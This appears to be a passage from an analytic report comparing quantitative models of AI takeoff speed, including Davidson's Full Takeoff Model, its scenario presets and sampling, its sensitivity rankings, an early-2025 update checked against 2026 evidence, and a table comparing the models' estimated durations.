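Estimating a duration with any of these models requires choosing a value for every input, and many of the inputs could plausibly be half or double the value chosen. Modellers turn that uncertainty into a range of durations in two ways. Some build named scenarios, setting every input to slow takeoff in the conservative scenario and to speed it up in the aggressive one. Others run the model thousands of times with randomly drawn inputs and count how often each duration comes up.

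Named scenarios are easier to follow because a reader can see each assumption. But when every value in a scenario favors a fast takeoff, or every value favors a slow one, the outcome is usually much less likely than any single value.

### Stacking and sampling

Suppose the median takeoff lasts three years and depends on five inputs, each with a one-in-ten chance of making takeoff at least 1.5 times as long. A conservative scenario in which every input lengthens takeoff by a factor of 1.5 makes it 1.5⁵ = 7.6 times as long, or 23 years. If the inputs are independent, the chance of a takeoff that long is only about 1 in 480, because when one input lengthens takeoff this much, the others usually have little effect or shorten it.

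In practice inputs often move together. Investors who rush into AI software will probably rush into chips as well. Let ρ be the correlation between each pair of *n* inputs, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they always move together. If their effects multiply, and each effect follows a bell curve on a log scale, the stacked scenario is

$$z = 1.28\sqrt{\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}}$$

standard deviations above the median. The 1.28 is the point on a bell curve that one value in ten exceeds. For the five inputs in the example, the formula gives:

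| Correlation between inputs | Chance of a takeoff of 23 years or more | Duration that one takeoff in ten exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 480 | 7.4 years |
| 0.2 | 1 in 61 | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 1 in 20 | 14 years |
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 23 years |

Stacking therefore gives a one-in-ten scenario only if the inputs always move together. Otherwise, the scenario becomes less likely as the modeller stacks more inputs. With ten independent inputs, the chance of an outcome at least as extreme as the stacked scenario is about 1 in 40,000. With a correlation of 0.5 between inputs, it is 1 in 24.

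### The Full Takeoff Model's presets

Davidson used both methods. The *Takeoff speeds report* lists five preset scenarios, which differ in how soon human-level AI arrives and in whether the inputs are best guesses or skewed in one direction. All the durations use his main measure, the time from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do 100%.

| Preset | Takeoff with AI automation | Takeoff without it |
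|---|---|---|
| Medium timeline, aggressive | 0.4 years | 0.9 years |
| Short timeline, best guess | 3.7 years | 16.5 years |
| Medium timeline, best guess | 5.0 years | 14.0 years |
| Long timeline, best guess | 15.7 years | 63.6 years |
| Medium timeline, conservative | 27.0 years | 46.5 years |

Takeoff lasts nearly 70 times as long in the conservative preset as in the aggressive one. In the aggressive preset, takeoff would last less than a year even if AI contributed nothing to its own development, because investment is rapid and the effective compute gap is small. In the conservative preset, AI's contribution shortens takeoff by a factor of only 1.7, compared with 2.8 in the medium best guess.

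An "aggressive" estimate here means a short takeoff, not necessarily an early date for human-level AI. If the training requirement for human-level AI stays fixed, a smaller gap between it and the requirement for AI that can do a fifth of cognitive work shortens takeoff but delays human-level AI. The less capable AI arrives later, so it has less time to speed up research.

### The sampled distribution

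Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the other method, which draws 10,000 random samples. Each input was as likely to fall between its conservative value and the best guess as between the best guess and its aggressive value. Davidson reports a median takeoff of 2.9 years from these samples, while the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives 3.6 years. Both figures assume that human-level AI arrives before 2100, and the difference between them is small compared with the spread of results.

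Fewer than 10% of the runs were as fast as the aggressive preset, and just over 1% were as slow as the conservative one. The comparison is rough because the sampling also varied the training requirement, but the presets are closer to the extremes of the model's output than to a range that should usually contain the truth.

Very short and very long takeoffs would be rarer if the inputs were independent. Davidson assumed a strong correlation between the growth rates of different kinds of AI investment, and a moderate correlation of the training requirement with both the size of the gap and investment growth. He now thinks he set these correlations too high, which would make very short and very long takeoffs too common. But his sampling method also pushes the other way, making them too rare, because no input can fall outside the range between its conservative and aggressive values.

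Setting every input to its best guess gives a takeoff of five years, which isn't the median outcome either. In the sampling, Davidson threw out any combination which implied that the AI of the time could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. This removed many cases with a low training requirement and a large gap, and cut the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3. The median takeoff fell to about four years, and then to about three once he allowed for the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than other work.

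He also repeated the sampling with a median training requirement of about 10^31 operations instead of 10^36, and separately adjusted the original results by hand for what the model leaves out:

| Share of outcomes faster than this | Original sampling | Lower training requirement | Davidson's own judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 years | 0.5 years | 0.3 years |
| 20% | 1.2 years | 0.7 years | 0.8 years |
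| 50% | 2.9 years | 1.7 years | 3 years |
| 80% | 7.6 years | 3.9 years | 10 years |
| 90% | 12.5 years | 6.1 years | 20 years |

His own range is wider at both ends. He generally lengthened his takeoff estimates by about 30%, because the model leaves out the time it takes to gather data, put AI to work in research and move people to new tasks. But he also added about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, mostly to allow for a sudden jump in capability.

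The *Takeoff speeds report* shows how rough the estimate behind that jump is. AI Impacts had found large discontinuities in 20 of the 38 technological trends it examined. Davidson divided this rate by four because the group had been looking for discontinuities, and by four again because general intelligence covers many skills and recent AI progress has been smooth. He then doubled the resulting 3%, based on an argument about the evolutionary step from chimps to humans, to get a 6% chance of more than ten years' progress at once around human level.

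### The inputs that matter most

To find out which inputs matter most, Davidson moved each one from its conservative to its aggressive value while holding the rest fixed. In order of their effect on takeoff's duration, the top seven were:

1. The training requirement for human-level AI.
2. The effective compute gap.
3. The parallel-work penalty.
4. The returns to software research.
5. How much easier AI research is to automate than the rest of the economy.
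6. How badly the tasks AI can't yet do hold back research.
7. How far extra thinking time can make up for less training.

The list includes no growth rates for money, chips or research staff, partly because takeoff is usually too short for them to make much difference. If chip production grows 40% a year instead of 22%, compounded continuously as in Davidson's figures, it is about 1.7 times as high after three years. That is a difference of less than a quarter of an order of magnitude, while the best-guess gap is four orders of magnitude.

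A researcher who updated the model in early 2025 got a similar result. Raising the annual growth of world spending on chips after wake-up from 19% to 40% shortened takeoff by about four months in the central scenario. Faster growth in the training run's share of the world's chips barely changed the date of full automation.

The ranking probably understates how much reallocation matters. A low training requirement leaves developers more room to raise their share of the world's chips during takeoff. When Davidson varies the requirement, he therefore also changes how much they can reallocate, but in the ranking he attributes the whole effect to the requirement. The fifth and sixth inputs also determine how much a laboratory gains by moving researchers away from automated tasks.

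Epoch AI itself calls the sensitivity analysis "superficial". The analysis changes one input at a time, so it can't show how inputs interact, and its ranking of inputs depends on how wide a range Davidson gave each one. An input can rank highly because he knew little about it and gave it a wide range, even if the model is not especially sensitive to it.

His strongest arguments for each end of the range fit the ranking well. For a fast takeoff, he cites evidence from brain sizes that the gap is small, and notes that AI budgets could quickly grow by a factor of 10 to 100. For a slow one, he supposes that AI trained on short tasks earns trillions of dollars, while the remaining work requires training on long tasks, which takes over five more orders of magnitude of compute.

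He also notes that AI took decades to go from beginner to champion in chess, Go and draughts, which is a reason to doubt any model in which AI crosses the human range in most paid work within ten years. He suggests progress in those games was slow because investment grew slowly and AI did none of the research. People who earn a living from a game also span a much narrower range of skill than everyone who plays it.

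### The early-2025 update

The original model put full automation at around 2040. The 2025 update changed two inputs. It raised the growth of effective compute from about 2.5-fold to twelvefold a year, based on Epoch AI's measurements. It also assumed that 2024 AI systems could already automate between 1% and 10% of AI research tasks, with 2.5% as the central figure. If AI has already come that far, the training needed for full automation falls from Davidson's 10^36 operations to about 2 × 10^32, assuming 2022 algorithms.

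Faster growth alone brought full automation forward to late 2034, and the lower requirement alone brought it forward to 2032. Together they brought it to late 2028. The update then set out three scenarios, with the gap measured from 1% automation instead of 20%:

| Assumption or result | Conservative | Central | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research that 2024's AI could automate | 1% | 2.5% | 10% |
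| Gap from 1% to 100%, in orders of magnitude | 8 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Yearly growth in training compute | Slows from 4-fold to 1.5-fold | Slows from 4-fold to 2.5-fold | Stays about 4-fold |
| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | 1.5-fold | About 3-fold, slowing later | 3-fold |
| Full automation | 2035 | 2027–28 | 2026 |

The conservative scenario, which gives a date of 2035, combines a large gap, weak current AI, slow hardware growth and slow software progress. The aggressive scenario, which gives 2026, also combines several assumptions, so both dates are much less likely than any one of the assumptions behind them.

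Takeoff from 20% to 100% lasts two to three years with the new inputs and four years without them. The changes brought the date forward by about twelve years but shortened takeoff by only one or two. The original model already included a surge in investment after wake-up and growing help from AI during takeoff, so faster growth beforehand mainly makes takeoff start sooner. The update puts superintelligence one to two years after full automation, a little later than Davidson's guess of under a year.

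### How the scenarios compare with 2026

With less than a month of 2026 left, the aggressive date is almost certainly too early. In Epoch AI's November test, no model met the standard Epoch expects of its own employees on any task. But some of the signs predicted in the aggressive scenario have appeared. In that scenario, AI does most of the research behind new mathematics papers soon after 2025, and in September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated, computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

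The conservative scenario's date is still possible, but recent evidence contradicts several of its assumptions. In the scenario, algorithms improve only 1.5-fold a year from the start, while the estimate based on overall capability is sixfold. The scenario also has AI making little difference to the speed of AI research until the early 2030s. In its October assessment, METR found that Anthropic was already improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Full automation could still take until 2035 if the last tasks prove much harder than the rest.

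The central scenario has been the most accurate so far. It projected that AI would be able to automate at least 10% of AI research by the end of 2025, 20% by the end of 2026 and 50% by the end of 2027. Anthropic's September figure, that Claude leads 26% of the company's model research, is close to that path, although leading a task is less than fully automating it.

But the central scenario also had AI making little difference to the overall pace until 2028, when it would be automating more than 80% of AI research. The acceleration METR measured has come earlier. One reason may be that the update's scenarios came from a spreadsheet that left out AI's contribution to research until about a year before full automation.

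A model can match events even when its inputs are wrong. In 2023 a reader ran the original model with a training requirement of about 3 × 10^29 operations and got 4% of AI research automated in 2024, 32% in 2026 and runaway progress in mid-2028. The 2026 figure is close to Anthropic's 26%. But the requirement was probably too low, since the largest training runs have probably passed it already. The original model's slow growth in effective compute may have offset that error.

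### Uncertainty about acceleration

Davidson's ranking concerns how long takeoff lasts. Tadepalli ranks the inputs to a different question, whether AI progress would keep accelerating with a fixed stock of chips and a fixed research staff. He calculates what share of the uncertainty about the answer would disappear if researchers learned one input's exact value.

| Input | Uncertainty it would remove |
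|---|---|
| Rate of efficiency progress | 45% |
| Growth of research staff | 11% |
| How research time divides between short and long tasks | 2% |
| Elasticity of substitution between tasks | 2% |
| Software's share of the growth in time horizons | 1% |
| Growth in time horizons | About 0% |
| All inputs except efficiency progress, together | 24% |

The remaining 31% depends on how efficiency progress combines with the other inputs, so learning only the rate of efficiency progress or only the other inputs would not remove it. Among the fifth of his simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, none accelerated, while 85% of the fastest fifth did.

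Efficiency matters this much because its central estimate is only 7% above the level needed for acceleration, and because estimates of it vary so widely. One of his sources implies that efficiency improves about 9% a year, and another implies that it more than triples each year. His range for efficiency spans almost a factor of five, compared with less than a factor of two for the growth of research staff. As in Davidson's analysis, the top input ranks first partly because so little is known about it.

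Better data on efficiency could therefore settle much of the argument about a software intelligence explosion, but not the question of how long a takeoff lasts. The training requirement and the gap matter more for Davidson's measure, which ends when AI can do everything. The returns to software research, the closest equivalent to Tadepalli's efficiency returns, come fourth on Davidson's list.

### The models side by side

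Much of the difference between the published durations comes from what each model measures. For each model in the table below, the last column names the only others that cover a similar enough period for even a rough comparison. The table omits Tadepalli's model and *GATE* because neither gives a central estimate of the time between two levels of AI capability.

| Model | Start and end | Held fixed | What can be reallocated | Central duration | Range | Compare with |
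|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model (Davidson) | AI could automate 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | Training each task needs, with 2020 algorithms | Money, chips, researchers, AI labour | 2.9 or 3.6 years; 4.3 for AI research tasks | 0.8–12.5 years in 80% of runs | 2025 update, using the 4.3 years |
| Early-2025 update | 20% to 100%, mainly of AI research tasks | As above, with 2022 algorithms | As above | 2–3 years | None given | Full Takeoff Model; Kwa |
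| Kwa | About a third to 99% of AI research automated | Growth path of computing | Researchers, to tasks AI can't do | 6–7 years | None given | 2025 update |
| *AI 2027* forecast (Kokotajlo and Lifland) | Superhuman coder to superintelligence | Training compute | AI labour, into research | About 1 year | 3 months to over 70 years (80% interval) | AI Futures Model |
| AI Futures Model, December 2025 (Lifland's inputs) | Automated Coder to superintelligence | AI's effects on chip supply and the wider economy | Researchers and AI labour | About 5 years simulated; about 2 by judgement | Simulated: 26% under 1 year, 43% under 3 | *AI 2027* forecast |
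| Gan | Automated Coder to expert-level AI | Growth of total computing | Chips, between customers, capability research and safety | 18 months, assumed | 15–28 months as research's share falls from 95% to 10% | None |
| Davidson and Houlden | Full automation of AI research to three more years of progress at the 2020–24 pace | Chips | AI labour, into research | About 7 months | 57% chance of that much progress within a year | None |
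| Davidson, Halperin and colleagues | AI does all software research and 5% of other work, to a mathematical singularity | Share of work automated | Economic output, into research | Within 6 years | None given | None |
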